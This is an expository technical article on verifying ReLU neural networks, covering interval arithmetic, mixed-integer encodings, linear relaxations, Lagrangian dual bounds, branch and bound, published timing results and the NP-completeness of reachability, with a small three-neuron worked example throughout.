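# Verifying ReLU networks with mixed-integer programs, linear relaxations and Lagrangian duals

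## The verification problem and what a lower bound proves

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some set. Testing cannot prove this, because a test runs the network on a finite sample, while a set such as "all slightly altered versions of this photograph" is in effect infinite. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, add that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail in new situations.

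The usual example is an image classifier, where a change that no person would notice can flip the label the network assigns. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. One can test a defence by attacking it with the best available search method and counting the successes, but Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that defences that looked successful at publication often fell later to a new class of attacks. A proof of robustness covers every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet.

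One large family of methods turns the proof into a minimisation. These methods define a number that is positive exactly when the network behaves correctly, then look for its lowest value over the whole set. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, gives that lowest value exactly, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods compute only a provable lower bound on it.

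### Networks, regions and margins

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, each of which hands its output to the next. Write a⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input. Layer k first computes

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾,

where the matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ and the vector b⁽ᵏ⁾ hold the numbers that the network learned in training. The entries of z⁽ᵏ⁾ are the pre-activations, one for each neuron in the layer. A hidden layer then applies the ReLU function (short for rectified linear unit) to every entry,

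a⁽ᵏ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾),

which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The last layer skips this step and outputs its z directly.

The difficulty comes entirely from that max. Without it, the network would be a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant), whose minimum over a box can be computed in one line of arithmetic. With it, even very small networks can compute functions that are not affine. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example with three hidden neurons that outputs the larger of its two inputs: max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

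The input region is the set of inputs for which the property must hold. For image robustness it is usually a box containing every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most ε. Tjeng and colleagues also restrict the box to valid images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, allow other shapes. They require only that the region be bounded and that one can optimise a linear function over it efficiently, so the region can, for instance, limit how many pixels may change.

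Verifiers express the property as a margin, a linear function of the network's output that is positive exactly when the property holds. A classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. If i is the correct class and j a wrong one, the margin is the logit of i minus the logit of j. With ten classes there are nine margins, which verifiers can check one at a time. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, defines robustness as every margin having a positive minimum over the region. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, also require a strictly positive minimum, while Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, count a minimum of exactly zero, which allows ties, as safe.

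One can also specify properties other than robustness. Bollig lists fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature get the same decision) and equivalence (a small network agrees with the large one it is meant to replace). Both compare two runs, so they need two copies of a network side by side. Robustness around one known image needs only one copy and is the simplest case to follow.

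### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1], and three hidden neurons:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a₃ = ReLU(x₁).

The margin is

y = c − a₁ − a₂ + a₃.

One can think of it as a two-class classifier in which the correct class scores c + a₃ and the wrong class scores a₁ + a₂. A larger c makes the property easier to satisfy. The constant is left unspecified so that the same three neurons can give true properties, false ones, and true ones that are hard to prove.

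To find the exact minimum, fix x₁ and vary x₂. The sum a₁ + a₂ is a convex function of x₂, so it is largest at an end of the interval, at x₂ = 1 or x₂ = −1. At either end one of the two neurons receives x₁ + 1, which is never negative, and the other receives x₁ − 1, which is never positive. The sum is therefore x₁ + 1, and the lowest margin for this x₁ is

c − (x₁ + 1) + max(0, x₁).

This equals c − 1 when x₁ is zero or more, and c − 1 − x₁, which is larger, when x₁ is negative. The exact minimum over the box is therefore c − 1, and the property holds exactly when c > 1.

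This worked because someone could look at three neurons and see the right order to fix things in. Real networks have thousands of neurons or more, and the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that solves every instance quickly.

### Bounds from below and from above

Let E be the exact minimum, and suppose a method returns a number B ≤ E. If B is positive, then E is too, so the property holds on the whole region. Lower bounds are useful because this proof doesn't require finding E or the input where it occurs. If B is zero or negative, the bound doesn't settle whether the property holds, because E may or may not be positive.

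Upper bounds are easier to find. The margin at any input in the region is at least E, so running the network on a single input gives a valid upper bound. For this reason, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) concludes that heuristic search is good enough here. If the margin at some input is negative, that input is a counterexample and the property is false.

An attack is such a search. The common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in the region, takes repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, and moves back to the nearest point of the region whenever a step leaves it. On the small network it works from most starting points. But wherever x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, which is a quarter of the box, all three neurons output zero, so the margin is c and its slope inside that zone is zero. An attack that starts inside the zone stays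 there and returns c, one more than the true minimum. Starting again outside the zone fixes this, and attackers use random restarts.

On real networks, PGD can miss an adversarial example even with random restarts. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small convolutional network and a handwritten eight. With 200 iterations, 10 random restarts and a perturbation limit of 0.1, PGD found no image that the network misclassified. Exhaustive search found an image within the same limit that the network classifies as a two.

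Li and colleagues obtained markedly tighter upper bounds than PGD on two standard image sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, by using a nonlinear solver to search for a low margin. They encode each ReLU exactly by writing z = p − q and a = p, where p and q are non-negative and their product is zero, so at most one of them can be positive. The solver may stop at a local minimum, as PGD may, but any assignment that meets the constraints is an actual run of the network, so its margin is a valid upper bound. In practice, they let the product rise to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ to keep the solver stable, and they estimate that this changes the bound by less than 10⁻⁵.

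### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest lower bound comes from bounding each neuron separately. Suppose every input to a layer lies in a known interval, and collect the midpoints in a vector μ and the half-widths in a vector r. Gowal and colleagues give the rule for the weighted sum:

new midpoint = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. The ReLU step is simpler still. Since max(0, z) never decreases as z grows, one applies it to the two ends of each interval. Repeating both steps layer by layer costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network, and De Palma describes the method as the least expensive of the incomplete verifiers, those that leave some queries undecided.

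In the small network both inputs have midpoint 0 and half-width 1. The half-widths of the pre-activations are 1 + 1 = 2, again 1 + 1 = 2, and 1, which gives the intervals [−2, 2], [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. After the ReLU, a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 2] and a₃ lies in [0, 1]. The margin subtracts the first two and adds the third, so the worst case takes both of the first at their upper ends and the third at its lower end:

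c − 2 − 2 + 0 = c − 4.

The true minimum is c − 1, which is 3 above the interval bound. Tjeng and colleagues note that interval arithmetic is optimal for first-layer pre-activations because the inputs vary independently, and here the network reaches both ends of all three intervals. The whole gap comes from then combining the intervals as if the neurons did not share their inputs. The value a₁ = 2 occurs only at the input (1, 1) and a₂ = 2 only at (1, −1), while a₃ = 0 requires x₁ ≤ 0, so no single input produces all three.

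Part of this loss of information can be avoided without extra computation. Gowal and colleagues fold the subtraction into the last layer's weights and bound the margin directly, instead of bounding each logit and then subtracting. Suppose the two logits of the small network were c + 2a₃ and a₁ + a₂ + a₃, which leaves the margin unchanged. Bounded separately, the first is at least c and the second is at most 5, so the margin is at least c − 5. Folding cancels one a₃ against the other before the intervals are applied, which restores the bound of c − 4.

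The error from interval arithmetic also depends on whether we need a lower or an upper bound. For Bollig's three-neuron network, which computes the maximum of two inputs, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 3] when both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The true range is [−1, 1], so the lower bound is exact and the upper bound is too high by 2.

The limits l and u on each pre-activation are called intermediate bounds, and nearly every method needs them, whether they come from interval arithmetic or elsewhere. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input unchanged over the whole region, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero throughout. In both cases the neuron is affine over the region and easy to handle. A neuron with l < 0 < u is called unstable because its phase, on or off, depends on the input. All three neurons of the small network are unstable.

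### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query. Liu and colleagues split completeness into two conditions, that the verifier never returns "unknown" and that it returns "violated" only when the property is false. All the methods in their survey are sound, but only some are complete.

Interval arithmetic is sound because its lower bound, c − 4, never exceeds the true minimum, but it is incomplete. An attack on its own can only refute a property. A verifier that treated a failed attack as a proof would be unsound, as the last row of this table shows. The attack in that row starts in the flat quarter of the box.

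| c | Interval bound (c − 4) | Exact minimum (c − 1) | Value from the attack (c) | The property is | The two bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | true | prove it |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | true | leave it open |
| 0.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | false | leave it open |

In both the second and third rows, the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, so someone who sees only the bounds cannot distinguish the two cases. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) responds to this situation by splitting the region and bounding each part again. Completeness is less useful in practice than the word suggests. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of the queries, though a longer limit raises that fraction.

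### Relaxations, multipliers and the chain of bounds

There is room for better bounds between c − 4 and c − 1, and most of them start from a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function under linear constraints and can be solved in polynomial time. The verification problem would be an LP without the ReLUs, because the margin and the weighted sums are linear and a box is a set of linear inequalities. The points (z, a) with a = max(0, z) form a bent line. Linear constraints that allow two points also allow the point halfway between them, but when the two points are on different arms of the bent line, the halfway point is not on the line, so linear constraints cannot describe the ReLU exactly.

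A relaxation replaces the exact problem with an easier one that has a larger feasible set. This set contains every real run of the network and some impossible ones, so the relaxed minimum is at most the true minimum. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) makes the same argument about outputs, that if a region containing all the network's outputs satisfies the specification, the true outputs do as well. The converse fails because a negative relaxed minimum may come from an impossible run. The corresponding input must therefore be checked on the real network before it counts as a counterexample.

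The relaxation gap is the true minimum minus the relaxation's bound. Interval arithmetic is a relaxation in which (a₁, a₂, a₃) may be any point of the box [0, 2] × [0, 2] × [0, 1], and its gap on the small network is 3 for every c. A tighter relaxation uses the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains a given set. The convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u is a triangle. Replacing each unstable ReLU with its triangle gives the triangle LP, whose minimum we call T.

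Another way to get a lower bound is to stop enforcing a constraint such as z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and add the penalty λ₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) to the margin, where the multiplier λ₁ is a number of either sign. Every real run of the network satisfies the constraint, which makes its penalty zero, so the minimum of the penalized problem cannot exceed E, whatever the multipliers. This fact is called weak duality.

Dvijotham and colleagues build their verifier on it. They maximise a violation, so their signs are reversed, but every choice of multipliers still gives a valid bound. One can therefore stop searching for better multipliers at any point and use the current bound. On the small network, setting all multipliers to zero lets the three pre-activations range over their intervals independently, so the minimum of the Lagrangian is c − 4. This is the interval bound, which a dual method has before it optimises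 the multipliers.

Write D(λ) for the bound from multipliers λ. The best dual bound is the largest D(λ) over all choices, and finding it is the Lagrangian dual problem. Salman and colleagues show that for ReLU networks this best value equals T, given the same intermediate bounds on both sides; the proof comes later, with the duals themselves. Everything then falls into one line:

D(λ) ≤ best D = T ≤ E ≤ y(x),

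for any multipliers λ and any input x that an attack may find in the region. On the small network with all multipliers at zero, the left end is c − 4, E is c − 1, and the right end is c or c − 1 depending on where the attack began.

The equality in the middle means that passing from the triangle LP to its dual loses no precision. If a dual bound is below T, the search stopped before reaching the best multipliers, and optimizing them further could close that part of the gap. No choice of multipliers in this dual can reduce the distance from T to E.

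## Encoding a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

To compute the exact minimum E, a program must represent the ReLU a = max(0, z) exactly, which linear constraints alone cannot do. It is enough to add one binary variable per neuron, whose value (0 or 1) selects one of the ReLU's two linear pieces. These variables turn the linear program into a mixed-integer program (MIP), which *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes as the root of many verification algorithms.

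### One binary variable per neuron

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation z, output a and intermediate bounds l and u. Let δ be a binary variable for its phase, with 0 for off and 1 for on. Tjeng and colleagues encode the neuron with four inequalities:

a ≥ 0,

a ≥ z,

a ≤ uδ,

a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The proof takes the two values of δ in turn.

Suppose δ = 0. The third inequality becomes a ≤ 0, which together with a ≥ 0 gives a = 0. Then a ≥ z implies z ≤ 0, so δ = 0 is feasible only when the neuron is off. The fourth inequality becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which always holds because l is a lower bound on z.

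Suppose δ = 1. The fourth inequality becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z gives a = z. Then a ≥ 0 means z ≥ 0, and the third inequality becomes z ≤ u, which again holds anyway.

So every solution satisfies a = max(0, z). Conversely, for every z between l and u, a = max(0, z) satisfies the constraints with δ = 0 if z is negative, δ = 1 if z is positive, and either value if z is zero. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves this equivalence for one neuron and applies it to every neuron to get an exact encoding of the whole network, which allows all the values the network can compute and no others.

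The argument holds only if l and u are valid bounds. Suppose someone entered 0.5 instead of the correct value, 2, as the upper bound for the first two neurons in the small network. The program would then exclude every input at which either neuron exceeds 0.5, and its minimum would be c − 0.5 instead of c − 1. With c = 0.8, it would return 0.3 and "prove" a false property. Bounds that are too wide leave the result correct but slow the search, sometimes by a lot.

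A stable neuron needs no binary variable. If l ≥ 0, the encoding sets a = z, and if u ≤ 0, it sets a = 0. The four inequalities would imply the same equations, since they are infeasible with δ = 0 when l > 0 and with δ = 1 when u < 0. But writing the equation directly removes the binary, which halves the number of on/off patterns that a solver might have to consider.

### The program for the small network

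The three pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], [−2, 2] and [−1, 1], so all three neurons are unstable and each gets a binary. The full program is to minimise

c − a₁ − a₂ + a₃

over inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], subject to

a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, a₁ ≤ 2δ₁, a₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2(1 − δ₁),

a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, a₂ ≤ 2δ₂, a₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 2(1 − δ₂),

a₃ ≥ 0, a₃ ≥ x₁, a₃ ≤ δ₃, a₃ ≤ x₁ + (1 − δ₃),

with δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ each 0 or 1.

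Fixing the three binaries leaves an LP that minimises the margin over a part of the box where the network is affine. There are eight such LPs, few enough to list.

| δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ | Inputs allowed | Margin there | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | c | c |
| 0, 0, 1 | only (0, 0) | c | c |
| 1, 0, 0 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ 0 | c − x₁ − x₂ | c − 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ | c − x₂ | c − 1 |
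| 0, 1, 0 | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ 0 | c − x₁ + x₂ | c − 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ −x₂ | c + x₂ | c − 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | only (0, 0) | c | c |
| 1, 1, 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | c − x₁ | c − 1 |

The smallest entry is c − 1, which matches the minimum found by hand. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) uses a program of this form for networks that classify a power grid's state as safe or unsafe.

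### How a solver searches the binaries

Listing every pattern is impractical for a real network, since 121 unstable neurons already allow about 10³⁶. A MIP solver tries to avoid checking most of them by using branch and bound. It first lets every binary take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an LP whose minimum is a lower bound on E. If that bound doesn't settle the question, the solver picks a binary and creates two subproblems, or nodes, fixing the binary at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. It solves an LP at each node and splits again where necessary.

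In the small network with c = 1.7, the true minimum is 0.7, so the property holds. The first LP has minimum c − 2 = −0.3, which is negative and so doesn't prove the property. The solver then splits on δ₁. With δ₁ = 0, the LP gives c − 1.5 = 0.2, which is positive, so the solver can discard that half without checking the four patterns inside it. With δ₁ = 1, the LP still gives −0.3. Splitting this node on δ₂ gives c − 1 = 0.7 on both sides, which completes the proof after five LPs. The solver never has to split on δ₃, because a₃ has a positive coefficient in the margin, so minimizing the margin lowers a₃ to its true value, max(0, x₁). With c = 2.5, the first LP would have minimum 0.5 and prove the property without any splits.

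To find the minimum margin, and not only its sign, a solver also keeps the lowest margin of any real run found so far. It can discard a node whose LP bound is no lower than that margin, and it stops when the lowest bound among the remaining nodes reaches the margin or comes within a set tolerance of it. Real runs are easy to find, whereas in many other MIPs with on/off constraints it is hard to find even one feasible solution. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, point out that one can pick any input in the region, run the network and read off all the other variables. However, a pattern of binaries chosen at random may not correspond to any input.

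### Encodings with one large constant

Fischetti and Jo were one of four groups that published encodings of this kind in 2017. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) replaced both u and −l with a single constant M that only had to be "sufficiently large". Optimisers call this the big-M method. Lomuscio and Maganti used it to check whether any input in a given set can lead to a forbidden output, which is a feasibility problem with nothing to minimise. Their main example was a network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. For one range of states with the pole leaning right, the solver found no state in which the network's output failed to favour a push to the right by the required amount.

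Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, used the same constraints but ran the slow MIP solver as rarely as they could. To find the highest output, their tool Sherlock starts from a random input and uses local search to increase the output until it can't improve it. It then uses the solver to look for an input that beats the current value by at least a small fixed amount. If there is one, the local search restarts from there. If there is none, the current value plus that amount is a proven upper bound. Sherlock needed only a handful of solver calls on many of their random test networks. With 250 densely connected neurons, however, neither Sherlock nor the rival solver Reluplex finished any case within 20 minutes.

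A large M leaves the encoding exact but makes the LP bounds very loose. Suppose all three neurons in the small network use the same M. When the binaries can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints only require a₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + M)/2 and a₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + M)/2. These upper bounds add up to x₁ + M, and the first LP has minimum c − M. With M = 2, the tightest valid choice for the first two neurons, the minimum is c − 2. With M = 10,000 it is c − 10,000, far below the c − 4 that interval arithmetic gives with very little computation. The LPs become useful only after the solver has fixed both δ₁ and δ₂, and by then it has listed nearly all the patterns.

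Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore gave each neuron its own M, computed by interval arithmetic, and dropped the binary variable for any neuron the interval showed to be stable. Compared with a uniform M of 10,000, this cut the time for one digit-recognition query from 478 seconds to 187 but raised the time for another from 517 to 764. Modern solvers already compute reasonable bounds on their own before they start, as Fischetti and Jo note, which may partly explain the mixed results.

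Two further measures helped more on the hard queries. Cheng and colleagues computed each neuron's bounds from small MIPs that span several layers, and they set the solver to branch on early layers first, since those neurons influence all the later ones. One query on a network with 200 hidden neurons, which had exceeded the one-hour limit, finished in 66 seconds. An easy query slowed from half a second to 328 seconds, because the preparation takes the same time whether or not the query needs it.

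Fischetti and Jo use two constants per neuron. They write z = p − q with p and q non-negative, as Li and colleagues do, and use the binary variable to force one of them to zero. The constants M⁺ and M⁻ are upper bounds on p and q, so they correspond to u and −l. Fischetti and Jo compute them layer by layer, solving one MIP per neuron for the largest p and another for the largest q, using the limits already found for earlier layers. They then timed the search for small changes to a handwritten digit that make the network output a chosen wrong label. The tighter constants raised the share of searches completed within 300 seconds from 24% to 98% on a network with 54 hidden neurons, and from 7% to 67% on one with 70. These times exclude computing the constants, which is done once per network and whose results can be saved to a file.

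The solver doesn't have to reach the optimum in these bounding problems to give a valid bound. While it looks for the largest z, it always has a proven upper bound on z, and any such bound is a valid u. Fischetti and Jo stop after a time limit and use the solver's current estimate, and Tjeng and colleagues also accept stopping early. Cheng and colleagues, however, write that the bounds are correct only if the solver reaches the optimum.

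### Three changes and what each was worth

Tjeng and colleagues built their verifier around three choices, of which, by their account, the four earlier systems had at most one.

The first is to use asymmetric bounds, with the true l and u in the inequalities, as Fischetti and Jo did. Consider a neuron with l = −10 and u = 1, and an LP solution with z = 0, where the true output is 0. The LP can raise a to at most 10/11 (about 0.91) with the true bounds, compared with 5 when M = 10 on both sides.

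They also compute the bounds over the perturbed region only. Fischetti and Jo's constants hold for every possible image, so they are reusable but wide. A proof about one image only needs bounds that hold near that image, where many neurons never change phase. In the small network, if we shrink the region to a box of half-width 0.2 around (0.6, 0), the pre-activations lie in [0.2, 1], [0.2, 1] and [0.4, 0.8]. All three neurons are then stable, so no binary variables remain and the margin is c − x₁.

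The last change is progressive bound tightening. Minimising and maximising z with an LP over the relaxed earlier layers gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues therefore run interval arithmetic first and use the LP only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined, because once a neuron is known to be stable, a tighter bound on it doesn't improve the encoding. For example, if the small network's margin, with c = 3, fed into another ReLU, interval arithmetic would put that neuron's pre-activation in [−1, 4], so it would look unstable. The LP would raise the lower bound to c − 2 = 1, showing that the neuron is stable and needs no binary variable.

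None of the earlier groups had released code, so Tjeng and colleagues measured how much each choice helped by removing it from their own verifier. They used a small convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, and let each pixel change by up to 0.1.

| Version | Computing bounds (s per image) | Search (s per image) | Total (s per image) | Mean nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
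| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 |
| LP for every bound, no interval step first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 |
| Bounds over all valid images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 |

Progressive tightening roughly halves preparation time but leaves the search tree unchanged. The restricted region matters more, since without it the solver visits about 340 times as many nodes. The third row also excludes 3,593 seconds spent once on the reusable bounds. Symmetric bounds perform worst by far, but 97% of their 4,598 seconds is spent computing bounds rather than searching. The ablation therefore shows that symmetric constants greatly slow this particular verifier, which solves many LPs to get its bounds. It is weaker evidence of how slow an older system with a faster bounding step would have been.

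### Exact error rates

With all three choices in place, the verifier could determine for every MNIST test image whether this network misclassifies any point in the allowed region. The adversarial error is the share of test images for which it does, including those it misclassifies without any perturbation. Before this, only bounds on the error were available. The errors that PGD found gave a lower bound, and those that an incomplete verifier could not rule out gave an upper bound. For the test network at 0.1, these bounds were 4.11% and 5.82%, and the exact error is 4.38%.

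Tjeng and colleagues repeated this for three more networks of the same architecture, each trained to withstand a larger change.

| Largest pixel change | Found by PGD | Exact error | Best earlier upper limit | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 3.5 s |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 7.3 s |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 5.1 s |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 5.1 s |

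At a perturbation radius of 0.4, PGD misses adversarial examples for almost a tenth of the test set. Tjeng and colleagues analyzed these misses using one random starting point per image, and found that the attack failed mostly on images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the region. They remark that someone could make a network look robust to PGD by training it so that its adversarial examples cluster there.

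A full pass over the test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores with Gurobi, a commercial solver. With the free solver Cbc, the verifier ran out of time on some images and could only bound the error at 0.1 between 4.30% and 4.82%. With GLPK, another free solver, the bounds were 3.50% and 7.30%.

### Unstable neurons and solve time

In the averages that Tjeng and colleagues report for five MNIST classifiers, all at a pixel change of 0.1, the computation needed for verification doesn't grow with the size of the network.

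| Network and training method | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained on a dual bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, trained on a dual bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Two hidden layers, trained on PGD attacks | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, trained on a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

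The first two networks have identical architectures and differ only in their learned weights, yet the second takes nearly 39 times as long. Training on a dual bound means adjusting the weights to improve a provable bound of the kind that Lagrangian multipliers give, and here it left far fewer neurons unstable. The network in the last row has about a hundredth as many ReLUs as the large convolutional one and takes almost seven times as long. (Its training used a bound from a semidefinite program, a more general convex problem than an LP.)

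This makes sense because a stable neuron gives each LP one more equation, which adds little computation, while an unstable neuron adds a binary variable that the solver may have to branch on.

But the number of unstable neurons explains only part of the difference, since the last network has about half as many as the second and is still slower. Tjeng and colleagues also point to the number of wrong classes that bounds alone can rule out. They check all wrong classes in a single program, with a binary variable for each class that might still get the highest score. The bounds eliminate between six and seven of the nine wrong classes on average for the small network trained on a dual bound, but none for the last network.

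A network with many unstable neurons can still be verified quickly. A residual network with 107,496 ReLUs for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had 1,906 unstable neurons on average but took only 15 seconds per image. For at least 90% of its images, the solver explored no more than one node. Unstable neurons slow the solver down when it has to branch on them, which it doesn't have to do if the first LP is tight enough to decide the verification question.

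Verification difficulty varies widely between images, which the averages don't show. For the slower of the two 4,804-ReLU networks, at least half of the images needed no branching, while the hardest needed 50,360 nodes. Removing small weights after training can also make a network easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues took the slow 500-neuron network and set the smallest 80% of weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. The ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the mean verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images left undecided after 20 minutes fell from 16% to 3%.

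### The encoding since then

All of these timings come from work published between 2017 and 2019, which used the solvers of that period. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports that the big-M encoding is still the most widely used formulation for optimising over a trained network. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes its popularity to its simplicity, although stronger formulations exist. Both papers say that its speed depends on the quality of the bounds, as Cheng and colleagues did in 2017.

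Giving the whole program to a general solver is no longer the leading verification method. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that this generally gives inaccurate bounds for networks with hundreds of unstable neurons, even with Gurobi. That fits the 500-neuron network above, whose 298 unstable neurons left one image in six undecided. The paper proposes a partial MIP, which keeps the variables of selected neurons binary and lets the others range between 0 and 1. Any selection gives a sound lower bound, but how tight the bound is depends on the selection. In the small network, relaxing only δ₃ still gives the exact minimum, c − 1, but relaxing only δ₂ gives c − 2, no better than relaxing all three.

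The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that all the top tools in recent editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, run their own branch and bound and compute the bound at each node by fast bound propagation. This method passes linear inequalities through the layers without an LP solver.

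## Why exact verification is NP-complete

Tighter constants and fewer binary variables made exact verification much faster, but they don't guarantee an answer in reasonable time on every network. Later improvements probably won't either, because exact verification is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient algorithm, even for networks far simpler than any in use.

### The decision problem

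Complexity theory classifies yes/no questions, so we restate the minimisation as one. An instance consists of a network, an input region described by linear inequalities, and a margin y, with all numbers written as fractions. The question is whether the region contains an input x with y(x) ≤ 0. A "yes" means the property is false. Sälzer and Lange (2022) study a slightly more general version in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, where the output must meet several linear conditions at once, and call it the reachability problem.

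An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for all of them. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

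A verifier has to answer the opposite question, whether the margin is positive on the whole region. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether there is none is coNP-complete, which is the same notion with "yes" and "no" swapped. A false property always has a short refutation, but some true properties have no short proof of any kind unless NP = coNP, which most researchers also doubt. Five LPs were enough to prove the property of the small network with c = 1.7, but there is no guarantee that the tree of LPs stays small for larger networks.

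### Guessing phases instead of inputs

The obvious certificate for a violation is the violating input, which one checks by running the network and looking at the sign of the margin. Katz, Barrett and colleagues used this certificate in 2017, when they introduced the verifier Reluplex and published the first proof that the problem is NP-complete. But a certificate must have polynomial length, and inputs are real numbers, which may need arbitrarily many digits. Sälzer and Lange point out that the 2017 proof does not show that, whenever a violation exists, some violating input has polynomial length.

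Rounding the input to a finite decimal can lose the violation. For a single input x in [0, 1], the margin ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 3x) equals |3x − 1|. The only violation is at x = 1/3, where the margin is zero, and 1/3 has no finite decimal form. Exact fractions avoid this problem, but they can get long. If twenty layers each triple the signal, the only violation may be at 1/3²⁰. The length of that fraction grows in proportion to the depth, which is harmless, but the proof needs a guarantee that no network makes it grow much faster.

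Sälzer and Lange avoid the difficulty by using a different certificate, one phase (on or off) for each ReLU. The check has three steps:

1. For each ReLU marked "on", write z ≥ 0 and a = z. For each one marked "off", write z ≤ 0 and a = 0.
2. Add the inequalities of the region, the weighted sums of the layers, and y ≤ 0.
3. Solve the resulting LP, which takes polynomial time.

Any solution to the LP describes a real run of the network on an input that violates the property. Conversely, any violating input puts each ReLU in some phase, and the LP for those phases is feasible. In the small network with c = 0.5, the certificate "on, off, on" restricts the inputs to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ and gives the margin 0.5 − x₂, so x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 is a solution. The certificate "off, off, off" fails because its margin is 0.5 everywhere, but membership in NP requires only that one certificate work.

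The phases also supply the missing bound on the length of the input. By a standard theorem, if an LP with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the LP. Some violating input therefore has polynomial length, and the original certificate works after all. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) replaced the certificate but knew of no argument for such a bound, which they derived in the 2022 version.

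The mixed-integer encoding also proves membership in NP, but it requires finite bounds on every neuron, which in general only a bounded input region guarantees. The phase argument doesn't require these bounds, and it also extends to properties that contain an "or", such as "some wrong class wins", because the certificate can specify which alternative holds.

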